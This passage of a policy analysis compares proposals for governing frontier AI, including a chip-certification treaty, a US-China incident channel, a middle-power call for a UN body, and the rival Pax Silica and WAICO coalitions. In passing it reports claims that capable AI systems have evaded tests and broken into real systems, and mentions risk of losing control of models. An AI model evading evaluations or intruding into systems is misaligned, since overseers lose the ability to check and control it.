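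Such a company would have to tell its government before it starts a training run, describe how it protects the model against theft, report its large data centres and share the results of its safety tests. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, expects these duties to become stricter. A company that at first only had to give notice could later have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually apply for a permit, as with rocket launches. Regulators could also hold back a model if its test results did not satisfy them.

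Auditors could check for secret training by sending cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an unreported run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is doing, which should make the checks easier for companies to accept.

An International AI Agency would then monitor whether the national systems work, so it would inspect governments' regulation first and try out audits of data centres only in a later phase. Like the IAEA, it would also promote research and share the benefits of AI among its members.

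Belfield adds a treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, to give states a reason to cooperate. No state could import the most advanced AI chips unless the agency had certified its regulation. Each chip would have a unique ID number in a registry, and auditors would make random checks that it was still where its owner said. Members would get access to chips and a share in the research, while states without a certificate would have to use older chips or build their own.

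Belfield thinks this could work because so few companies make what a frontier developer needs. Each sensitive good controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. He thinks international rules could focus on the five to ten largest AI developers. He admits that his scheme would be much less useful if cheaper training methods made large concentrations of chips unnecessary.

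The scheme is fairer than the non-proliferation treaty in one respect, because any state could earn a certificate by regulating its companies, while no other state can now meet the treaty's cutoff date. But Belfield also proposes that a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies train frontier models, and he leaves agreements with adversaries until the last of its five phases. If governments adopted the whole package, a few allies would build the best models, certified states would buy chips, and the rest would get neither. That would be quite close to a non-proliferation-style split, even though no treaty would name the states in each class.

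Withholding chips also works against a country that imports them but would do little to the United States, whose companies design most of them. When Belfield wrote, an American executive order required developers to report their largest training runs, but Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. No federal law or regulation now specifically requires AI companies to notify the government of safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, according to Lee and Hedlin in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*. An agency that applied Belfield's standards today would probably have to refuse a certificate to the United States, the country with the most chips.

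### Non-proliferation with norms of use

Emery-Xu and his co-authors, who are political scientists, ask which ways of governing a dangerous technology have worked before. They begin with researchers at a small drug company in Raleigh, North Carolina, who used AI to search for toxic molecules. Within hours, the researchers had found 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX and many that the software predicted to be far deadlier. The authors fear that future models will make such discoveries common in many fields.

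For technology that matters to armed forces, they think only four arrangements are potentially viable.

| Arrangement | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Non-proliferation plus norms of use ("NPT+") | States stop the technology from spreading and agree on how its holders may use it | AI may be harder to contain than nuclear weapons |
| Intrusive monitoring | States or an international body supervise AI development in every country | Great powers have resisted it, and some of the technical problems may have no solution |
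| International monopoly | One organisation controls the most advanced AI | Governments give up some of their sovereignty |
| Hegemony | One actor pulls so far ahead that nobody can catch up | Nothing obliges the winner to show restraint |

They regard NPT+ as the only multilateral option with a strong historical precedent. Existing holders would keep the technology and accept shared expectations about its use, which governments would enforce. Outsiders would be denied the most advanced AI. If NPT+ followed the nuclear model, inspectors would spend most of their time in states without the technology. The authors note that the IAEA has mostly monitored regional powers. Members of the nuclear treaty gained a more stable world and some help with peaceful uses, and the authors count both among its achievements.

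NPT+ would therefore require less of Washington and Beijing than Belfield's proposal, which makes it easier to imagine them agreeing to it. But because it lets the leading companies keep building, it does little about the risk that they will lose control of their models. It deals much better with the danger that a small group or a hostile government gets hold of a model that can design poisons.

The paper acknowledges that it found no clear example of major powers holding back a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Software is also especially hard to inspect. An inspector can count the shells in a store without making them less useful, but a cyber weapon loses its value once a rival knows what it is. The paper concludes that it is too early to say whether non-proliferation, verified restrictions or a monopoly would suit AI best.

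The claim that great powers have never submitted to processes as invasive as the IAEA's goes slightly too far. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's bases and kept a permanent watch outside one factory in each country. But they were counting missiles, which supports the point about software.

### Washington and Beijing first

The United States and China could make an agreement with each other without deciding which countries belong to which class. Trump and Xi Jinping took a first step in Beijing in May 2026 by agreeing to launch a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to the Center for International Security and Strategy's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). At their next summit, in Washington on 24 and 25 September, they announced that they had established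 the dialogue and would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

The White House calls its AI dialogue with China the Super Intelligence Dialogue, because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for the whole technology. Beijing calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two official texts, which otherwise match closely. Both governments promised to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to hold another exchange by or in November.

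Neither the US nor China promised to limit anything. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi said that AI must always remain under human control. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) argues that the dialogue and the channel have no enforcement or verification, so they should not be mistaken for arms control.

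Even an incident channel needs some domestic regulation behind it. Each government would first have to make its own large AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy whom VOA interviewed, expects that the governments would likely use the channel if an AI agent broke into computer systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thinks they would concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

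Lee and Hedlin doubt that either government would have much to send through the channel. American bills on incident reporting have stalled in Congress. The federal centre that tests AI models has a budget of $15 million a year, against almost $90 million for its British counterpart, even though American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one. China's government has more power over its companies, and its internet regulator recently began to require safety tests and safeguards against loss of control. But several ministries share supervision, and no single specialised body does what the American centre does.

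The November exchange produced little that outsiders can see. Shortly before the leaders met, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were setting up a direct channel for prompt warnings and expected to compare ways of "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). But VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the emergency mechanism Bessent had discussed in September with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng was still not working by 16 November. Senior officials were mostly contacting one another directly instead.

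Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely to guard against AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says they agreed on minimum guardrails but gives no details. This claim is best treated as unconfirmed. It is also unclear whether officials held a separate session of the Dialogue that month.

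Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations between the United States and China allow. He believes China is close enough behind the United States to think it can catch up, so it has little reason to freeze the race. He still sees some use in talks, because they would help both governments understand the risks better.

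### What the American and Chinese experts propose

Researchers from the two countries have gone further than their governments. Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Two participants, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai, published recommendations shortly before the September summit. Reuters covered the recommendations in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, published in The Straits Times.

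Sisson and Jiang both start from the risk that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network or launch a cyber operation, leaving the government under attack only minutes to decide whether its rival had ordered it. Sisson argues that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wants explicit red lines that bar AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack the systems that control them. He would also protect energy, finance and healthcare.

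Jiang adds that the two countries need a common definition of "meaningful human control". Without one, each could use the phrase while giving its machines as much freedom as it liked. He also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents, so that one government could tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

The "nuclear-style" label can mislead, because these proposals resemble the Cold War agreements on avoiding accidental war more than they resemble the IAEA. As reported, they include no inspectors, data centre visits or limits on computing power, so they would not stop anyone from training a more capable model. Jiang and Sisson would limit what AI may do in a crisis, while Belfield would limit who may build it.

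Human control over nuclear weapons is also the part of the agenda already agreed, since Joe Biden and Xi endorsed the principle in November 2024. The hotline is more doubtful. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University points out that Chinese officials refused to answer their American counterparts' calls in February 2023, when a Chinese balloon drifted over the United States. She says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leadership has decided on a response, which can take days. A hotline for incidents that unfold in minutes would need officers who are allowed to answer before that decision is made.

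Neither government has endorsed these recommendations. A newer study, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), whose twelve authors include Chinese and Western scholars, argues that verification would let each country make AI safety commitments with more confidence that the other was keeping its own, and that this could help them cooperate on more issues. It draws on past cooperation to examine the idea's limits and possibilities.

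### The middle powers' call

On 21 September, three days before the Washington summit, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a joint statement, "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Its endorsers included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore and South Africa, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. Leaders from Kenya, the United Arab Emirates, Türkiye and Kazakhstan also signed, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign.

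The signatories want AI companies to publish safety protocols, test every advanced model before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want countries in every region to have scientific expertise and the means to evaluate models, so that the gap between countries does not widen.

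Their largest request is for UN members to explore creating a new institution. It would set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when an AI system crosses a defined capability threshold. Guterres welcomed the idea and said governments should build on what already exists.

The signatories seem to have turned to the UN partly for practical reasons. They say that capable AI systems have recently evaded tests and broken into real systems, and most of the companies responsible answer to other governments. A deal between Washington and Beijing would exclude the signatories, and an agency that grew out of a few rich countries' institutes would exclude some of them. They would have a seat in a UN body. They already have one in the Global Dialogue, but it cannot test models or check whether promises are kept.

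The Call is not binding, so governments would still have to negotiate the thresholds, the tests and the institution. Its trigger, capability, is also harder to apply than Belfield's measure of computing power. Capability is closer to what people fear, but a company can estimate its use of computing power before training begins and may not know what a model can do until training ends. Governments that met only after a model had crossed the capability threshold would be discussing it after it had been built.

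### A data centre in Indonesia

The designs differ most clearly in how they would affect a country that wants to use advanced AI but has no prospect of leading in it. Suppose an Indonesian company plans a data centre with 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 design, to serve banks, hospitals and government offices. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, the chips could also complete a training run of 10^26 calculations in about two months. A centre built for ordinary services would therefore be large enough to interest Belfield's inspectors.

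Under the Secure Chips Agreement, Indonesia could not import the chips until it had a certified system of regulation. It would have to pass a law on training runs, employ people who could enforce it and let auditors check where the chips were. In return, it would have a claim to the chips that did not depend on one foreign ministry's goodwill. Indonesia's influence over the standards is less certain. Belfield would build the agency out of a network of national AI safety institutes, and all the members he lists are rich economies. If Indonesia declined to take part, the hospitals would have to rent computing power abroad.

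Under NPT+, Indonesia would be among the states that accept limits. Whether it could build the centre would depend on what the holders of advanced AI chose to restrict, and Emery-Xu and colleagues do not tie NPT+ to chips. Holders who worried more about finished models than hardware might allow the centre but insist that the best models stay on servers elsewhere.

An agreement between Washington and Beijing would not mention Indonesia. If an agent running in the Jakarta centre broke into an American network, the two governments might contact each other through the incident channel, but neither would be obliged to tell Jakarta. The centre's supply of chips would still depend on American export policy. The US Commerce Department announced a rule on 16 November to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. It requires licences for shipments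 to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies with headquarters in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. An American cloud company could therefore build the same centre without the licence that the Indonesian company would need.

If the United States and China later agreed to cap training runs, a developer who wanted to exceed the cap could rent the centre. The two governments would then have to ask Indonesia to accept a rule it had no part in writing, or cut off its chip supply.

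Of the plans, the middle powers' would give Indonesia the most say but do the least to get its data centre built. Its duties would fall mainly on model developers. Indonesia could build the centre and might get help evaluating the systems it runs there. If someone used the centre to train a model that crossed a threshold, Indonesia could expect to be included when governments met to discuss it. But none of the Call's demands concerns chip sales, so the company would still need its American licence.

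### Two powers and everyone else

A treaty binds only its members, but the United States and China could still bind other countries in practice, because their companies supply most of the models and their governments decide what those companies may export. People in Jakarta, Nairobi or Berlin, who vote for neither government, have reason to suspect that rules written by the United States and China would protect the two countries' advantage, as the five nuclear-weapon states protected theirs at the 2026 review conference.

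China would find the objection awkward to answer, because an agreement between two governments would exclude all others. When reporters asked on 16 November about Pax Silica, the American-led coalition, the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings.

Supporters of starting with the two powers can reply that only they have much to restrict. Belfield's five to ten developers are nearly all based in one of the two countries, as are the companies that run most of the data centres. A cap on the largest training runs would not constrain Indonesia today. Hardly anyone thought the United States and the Soviet Union needed Brazil's permission to limit their own missiles, and the resulting treaties also made countries that had no say in them safer.

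The reply is persuasive for limits that the two governments place on themselves, but much weaker for limits they place on others, and the Jakarta centre shows how quickly the first kind leads to the second. Because any given ability gets cheaper to build over time, a cap that binds only the United States and China will become less effective each year. Eventually they will need other states to join, and those states can ask for something in return. The non-proliferation treaty offered help with nuclear energy, and Belfield's proposal offers chips. The Super Intelligence Dialogue has nothing comparable to offer.

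For now, the complaint about legitimacy concerns rules that do not exist. The two powers with the most to restrict have not agreed to restrict anything, which is consistent with the finding by Emery-Xu and colleagues that great powers have rarely held back a weapon they could not replace. The signatories of the Call cannot force the two powers to accept limits, but they control large markets, and the European Union already regulates the most powerful general-purpose models sold in the EU. If the governments that signed also made independent testing a condition of sale, American and Chinese developers would have to accept the tests or lose those customers, whether or not the UN ever creates the institution.

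## The case for coalitions led by Washington or Beijing

Neither the United States nor China signed the middle powers' Call. Each is instead gathering countries around its own AI industry, the United States through Pax Silica and China through the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The UN's Scientific Panel estimates that the United States has roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15 per cent, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Most governments that want advanced AI soon will have to get it from one of the two, and joining a coalition is a way to seek better terms.

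American officials justify a US-led coalition by arguing that a global regulator would slow AI down and that trusted partners should protect its supply chain from China. Chinese officials argue that too few countries benefit from AI and that WAICO will help the others catch up.

### Why Washington rejects global control

When the UN Security Council debated AI in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to take centralised control of AI. He preferred to leave the spread of AI to free citizens and sovereign states.

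The White House had set out its alternative that July in its AI Action Plan. According to Scott (2025), in *Washington's Quest for AI Dominance*, the plan aimed for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Other countries would build on an American "AI tech stack", from data centres to language models. In August Kratsios told digital ministers from several Asian countries that American AI was "open for business". The argument, roughly, is that countries benefit from AI by using it and can start as soon as they buy it, while rules agreed among 193 governments would take years and might hold back the companies that make the technology.

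Washington does sign international statements if they leave it free to act. At the Paris summit in February 2025, 58 countries endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused, complaining that it lacked "operational clarity" and neglected national security. A year later, the United States and China were among the 86 countries that endorsed the voluntary New Delhi declaration. Nawar concludes in *Global AI governance at a crossroads* that Washington accepts voluntary coordination but refuses anything that could grow into a supranational limit. The Paris statement was not binding either, so Washington presumably objected to where it might lead.

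US domestic policy is consistent with this. An executive order Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026 invites developers of the most capable models to give the federal government up to 30 days' access before release. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out compulsory licensing, so Washington has little reason to let the UN license American companies.

### Pax Silica

In October 2025 China announced tighter controls on exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, then suspended them for a year after Trump met Xi Jinping. China has more than 90 per cent of the world's capacity to refine rare earths and make permanent magnets, and Malaysia, in second place, has 4 per cent, according to *US moves to deepen minerals supply in AI race with China* (Free Malaysia Today, 2025). In an interview in the same article, Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary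 of state for economic affairs, said he wanted American companies to build new technology "without being subject to coercive dependencies".

Helberg invited eight governments to the White House for 12 December: Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the Netherlands, Britain, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Australia. Some had important chip companies and others had useful minerals. Earlier American initiatives had concentrated on minerals, and the Biden administration's had brought together a dozen or more core countries. Helberg started with producers and wanted to cover every layer of the technology, including energy, refining, chips, data centres and transport.

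In *Pax Silica signals US shift from chips to full AI stack*, he describes a plan for governments to invest together in factories, data centres and refineries so that no single supplier can cut everyone else off. He also said that official policy was "to do whatever it takes to win the AI race". According to Gizmodo, he told Politico that partners who aligned their economic policies could block the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad, by stopping China from buying ports and major highways. That is hard to reconcile with his description of the strategy as "America centric" and not a reaction to China.

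Members sign a non-binding declaration to cooperate in protecting sensitive technology and critical infrastructure from "undue access, influence, or control", which leaves each government to decide which access is undue. At a second summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the European Union, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama joined, bringing the total to 24. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement.

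The United States and 34 other countries also signed an AI Opportunity Statement at the June summit. The Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the AI Opportunity Partnership* lists its themes, which include regulation that favours innovation, support for start-ups, and research. IANS's *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026) reports that Helberg told partners there was "no ceiling to technology". "Security" in Pax Silica therefore mostly means keeping technology and supplies out of a rival's hands. The coalition's programme offers little to a government worried that a model might escape its developer's control.

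Members get access to shared investment projects. On 1 July the State Department invited bids for three agreements worth $1 million to $50 million each, using money that Congress set aside under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to support the semiconductor industry. The money would pay for a digital system that records where chips and minerals come from and speeds them through customs, starting with Panama's ports. The three agreements would total at most $150 million, less than half the UN Advisory Body's lowest estimate of what developing countries need for AI each year.

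At a private meeting on 23 July about the summer's summits, several officials and experts asked what Pax Silica had to offer, since it had no public framework or roadmap (Tanner and colleagues summarise the discussion without naming speakers). Some of that work has since begun. On 15 November ten members, including India, Japan, Qatar and Britain, signed a San Francisco Declaration that proposes five working groups. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) lists their subjects as policies that favour innovation, AI use in key sectors, supply chains, secure logistics hubs, and the security of AI systems. WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026) adds that participants at the retreat discussed what the groups could deliver within six months.

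Replacing Chinese refineries will take much longer. China is the largest refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70 per cent, according to International Energy Agency data cited in *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. This dominance is a strong reason to diversify supply, but Pax Silica's members will remain exposed to Chinese export controls for years.

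### The hold on Anthropic's newest models

The coalition is more useful to its members if they can rely on American companies to supply them. In June 2026 the Trump administration gave them reason to doubt that they can by holding up the release of Fable 5, one of the newest models from the American company Anthropic. Cameron Kerry, a co-author of the Brookings briefing on the summits, called the decision an "embargo" in the title of an article on 1 July and thought it damaged the administration's hopes of exporting American AI.

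The decision came within days or weeks of the Washington summit, where American officials were asking partners to build on American technology. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reported reactions to the decision on 26 June, the summit's second day. In its 9 June safety report on Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A government could reasonably worry about foreign access to such models, whether or not this finding led to the decision. But foreign customers had little warning, and the executive order that ruled out compulsory licensing was only a few weeks old.

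European officials responded by stressing "digital sovereignty", meaning less dependence on foreign technology. Omran Sharaf, the UAE's assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology, said his country sought "strategic autonomy" by working with trusted partners. He added that the United States needed its technology used around the world to keep its economic and political weight.

A week later Sharaf told Axios that partners should be included in decisions about controlling advanced technology, so that all of them applied similar standards "rather than having something that gets imposed". The EU had sent a delegation to arrange a regular dialogue with Washington on frontier models, chips and cybersecurity. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that an EU representative said European legislation was "not up for negotiation". At the July meeting, participants said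 that many Pax Silica signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models.

The hold did not drive these governments away. The EU and several of its members joined Pax Silica the same week they complained, perhaps because they thought they were more likely to be heard inside. Few of them dispute that some models are too dangerous to sell to everyone, but they want to know in advance how Washington will decide and to have some part in the decision. Pax Silica does not yet give them either.

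Allies had doubts before the hold. Scott wrote in August 2025 that American trade threats and sudden diplomatic decisions had led governments to reconsider a relationship they had long taken for granted. The EU was putting billions of euros into its own AI industry, and Japan and Australia planned to support local firms. Such projects can add to a coalition's supply of chips and models, but a government with alternatives is also less likely to follow American instructions.

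### Hassabis's standards body

Pax Silica has no procedure for testing AI models. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed one on 14 July 2026. *The Politics of Inevitability* (Schoemaker, 2026) describes his proposal as an industry-funded standards body, based in the United States, that would vet frontier models before they reached the American market. Hassabis modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. Brokers who deal with the public must belong to FINRA and pay for it. FINRA writes rules for them, examines their books and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises it.

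Such a body is attractive because it could start work without a treaty. Companies could also pay for evaluators whom the thinly funded federal testing centre cannot afford. Foreign developers would have to meet the standards to sell in the United States, and the size of that market would give them reason to do so. Governments elsewhere could then buy models that somebody had at least checked.

The obvious worry is that companies would pay their own examiners. FINRA has the same problem, but the SEC can overrule it, and a broker who leaves loses the right to trade with the public. An AI version would need similar government backing, which would probably require a law from Congress, and the June executive order runs counter to that. Without such a law, a company that disliked its test results might release the model anyway.

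Foreign governments would have no vote in this body, even though their citizens would use the models it approved. Schoemaker, who directs a digital governance centre at the Geneva Graduate Institute, therefore treats the proposal and Pax Silica as parts of one American model, in which Washington controls the supply chain and the industry writes the rules for the market that depends on it. Hassabis's plan could still make people abroad safer, because faults could be found before an American release, but it would not settle whether those people could get access to the model.

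### What Beijing offers

The Chinese government proposed WAICO on 26 July 2025, days after the White House released its Action Plan. On CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster's English channel, officials present WAICO as a response to developing countries' call to narrow the digital divide and as a way to practise multilateralism. Xi put the idea to Asian and Pacific leaders in South Korea in November 2025. In June 2026 the government said it was speeding up preparations and that all parties were welcome to join, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

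Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in the city. Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela signed, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam followed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

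The organization's stated aims include expanding international cooperation and giving more countries access to AI technology and services, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) from the RCC, an association of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities. *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, on the Russian business site Klerk.ru, adds that members would coordinate national strategies, run joint research and training, and help one another use AI in industry and medicine.

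China was the first country to ratify the agreement. By November, 38 countries had signed, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* and Klerk.ru, though The Standard reports 37. Klerk.ru also reports that both the agreement and Russia's acceptance of it took effect on 26 November. Members had already held a first summit in Beijing.

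The most concrete part of China's offer to developing countries is its open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with enough hardware can run them. The Times of Central Asia reports that Xi has promoted these as a more accessible alternative to American systems. A hospital in Lomé that has downloaded one can keep using it whatever a foreign government decides, but it could lose access to a model that runs on an American company's servers. At the July conference in Shanghai, Chinese planners also published a collection of AI projects from more than 20 countries and an action plan for cooperation in eight areas, from computing to security.

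The offer has limits. China cannot recall the models it has published, but it can stop publishing new ones. Xi criticised restrictions on advanced semiconductors in his July speeches, according to La Verità, and said AI should be a symphony of international cooperation rather than one country's solo. But Reuters reported in August that Beijing was considering restricting overseas access to some of its leading models, and participants in the July meeting saw Chinese companies moving towards staged releases under commercial pressure. The hospital also needs chips, and WAICO cannot issue American export licences.

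Beijing says that none of this competes with the UN. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) states that WAICO follows the purposes of the UN Charter, and António Guterres attended the signing. Klerk.ru reports that WAICO will rely on the UN as its central platform. States would apparently discuss global rules at the UN while WAICO delivers technology, training and joint projects. This division is workable on paper, but WAICO also plans to coordinate national strategies, which is close to the work on compatible rules that the General Assembly gave the Global Dialogue. China will run WAICO until it has its own staff.

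At the July meeting, speakers said WAICO offered more optics than clear commitments, and that Chinese help had reached other countries mainly through published models. They also said few African states had taken part, which is hard to reconcile with ten African signatures out of 29. Their point about commitments is stronger, since Iran's delegation in Beijing was still proposing a department for AI ethics and asking for affordable access to models and computing power. The delegation also accused the United States and Israel of using AI in their war on Iran, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Governments have kept military AI out of the Global Dialogue, so Iran may find WAICO a convenient place to raise it.

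### Whether smaller states have to choose

Schoemaker argues that both coalitions reduce governance to a choice of supplier. Within two weeks in July, governments heard from the UN in Geneva, Hassabis and Xi, while Pax Silica continued. In his view, a country that will never host a leading AI laboratory has to ask whose system it will legitimise by joining, and comes to believe that it can only choose among blocs. He thinks the UN offers an alternative because it would answer to all states instead of one capital or industry.

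| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Declaration that binds nobody | Organisation with a founding agreement that states ratify |
| Signatories, November 2026 | 26 | 37 or 38 |
| Main purpose | Secure supplies of minerals, chips and AI among trusted partners | Wider access to AI, training and joint projects |
| Who may join | Partners that Washington accepts | Any country, according to Beijing |
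| Loyalty | Draft letter would bar membership of rival initiatives | No comparable demand reported |

The best evidence for the charge is a draft letter from the US State Department to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. Reuters reported on it on 14 August 2026, and The Indian Express reprinted the story as *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," officials wrote, urging countries to "choose deliberately". They wrote that membership of Pax Silica could not be "held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft did not name China, but an American official told Reuters that countries could not have it both ways. China's embassy in Washington replied that politicising technology would only stifle progress.

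The official found it difficult to see how a country could be a trusted partner in one technology system while signing up for an initiative "designed by China to advance a competing vision for AI". This concern has some merit, because members that share information about weak points in their chip supply must trust each other not to pass it on, and export controls fail if one member quietly resells the goods. Co-Com, the Western export-control group of the Cold War, could hardly have worked with a member that also coordinated its industrial plans with Moscow.

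Defenders of Pax Silica also point out that WAICO commits its members to very little. But this is hard to reconcile with the argument from trust. If WAICO is mostly for show, a country that joins it has promised Beijing nothing that would endanger its American partners, and there is little reason to make it leave. Washington could check specific projects instead, for instance by refusing to put sensitive equipment in a plant with Chinese contractors. *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (The Times of Central Asia, 2026) takes much the same view. It calls the American concern understandable but says the question is what Kazakhstan has agreed to do under WAICO and whether that affects particular Pax Silica projects.

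Kazakhstan was the only country known to be in both coalitions. Its AI minister signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington in June, and its government signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai three weeks later. *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, explains that the country needs technology from both powers and wants a say in the rules. At the Shanghai conference, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev said that no country should remain only a consumer of AI.

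After the Reuters report, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan pushed back. Uzbekistan has signed the WAICO agreement but is keen to expand cooperation with the United States (bne IntelliNews, 2026). A week after the report, the State Department had not publicly adopted the draft's position. In November, The Standard still described Kazakhstan as belonging to both coalitions. Kazakhstan was not among the ten signatories of the San Francisco Declaration that month, but neither were the EU, Germany and the Netherlands, so its absence was not necessarily a punishment.

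Kazakhstan could refuse to choose partly because the United States needs it. It produced about 40 per cent of the world's mined uranium in 2025 and supplied 28 per cent of the uranium delivered to American power stations, more than any country except Canada. A company there also plans to produce 15 tonnes a year of gallium, a metal used in some chips. Laos and Togo, which have also signed the WAICO agreement, lack comparable leverage, so their governments would have less room to argue if Washington sent them the same letter. The charge of a forced choice therefore overstates what has happened so far, but it is a fair warning about what could happen to poorer countries.

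Choosing Washington would not guarantee access either. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November, but the chip licensing rule that the US Commerce Department announced the next day covers Singapore just as it does Indonesia and Brazil, two members of WAICO. Singapore is an obvious place for Chinese companies to rent computing power, so Washington has a sound reason to include it even though it signed. But the rule means that a government could give up WAICO for Pax Silica and still have to apply for a licence for every shipment.

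Singapore and Australia both kept talking to Beijing about AI in the days after signing. In GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world's AI alliances?* (2026), the political analyst Ian Bremmer gives a reason for such caution. He thinks Pax Silica is good and overdue, but doubts that governments should stake their future on Trump's policies, which may not outlast him. Factories, power stations and data centres take years to build and run for decades. A government that gave up its Chinese suppliers to satisfy this administration could find the next one following a different policy.

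## The case for many overlapping bodies

Some researchers and diplomats think governments ought to belong to many AI bodies at once. They argue that AI raises too many different problems for a single forum, and that states will get further if they tackle each problem with partners suited to it. American officials, by contrast, see Kazakhstan's membership of both Pax Silica and WAICO as a problem.

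The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, makes the fullest version of the argument in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A regime complex is a set of partly overlapping bodies that govern one matter, with none in charge of the others. Climate change has one, which nobody designed as a whole. Governments negotiate under a UN convention, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses the science, the Green Climate Fund pays for projects, the G20 gives large economies a place to bargain, and big cities run their own network.

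The Carnegie researchers were responding to a proposal that Sam Altman and two other founders of OpenAI made in spring 2023 for an equivalent of the IAEA for superintelligence. António Guterres had supported the idea. By March 2024, the researchers thought, the search for a single institution had faded. The middle powers' Call has since partly revived it. The researchers prefer a web of bodies because institutions can then work on science, access and military uses at the same time, and governments can choose the members for each task. Governments also don't have to wait for a treaty, because they can start with voluntary promises that existing organisations can build into their work later.

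### Who needs to be in the room

The researchers divide the work into four functions. Some need nearly every state and others only a few.

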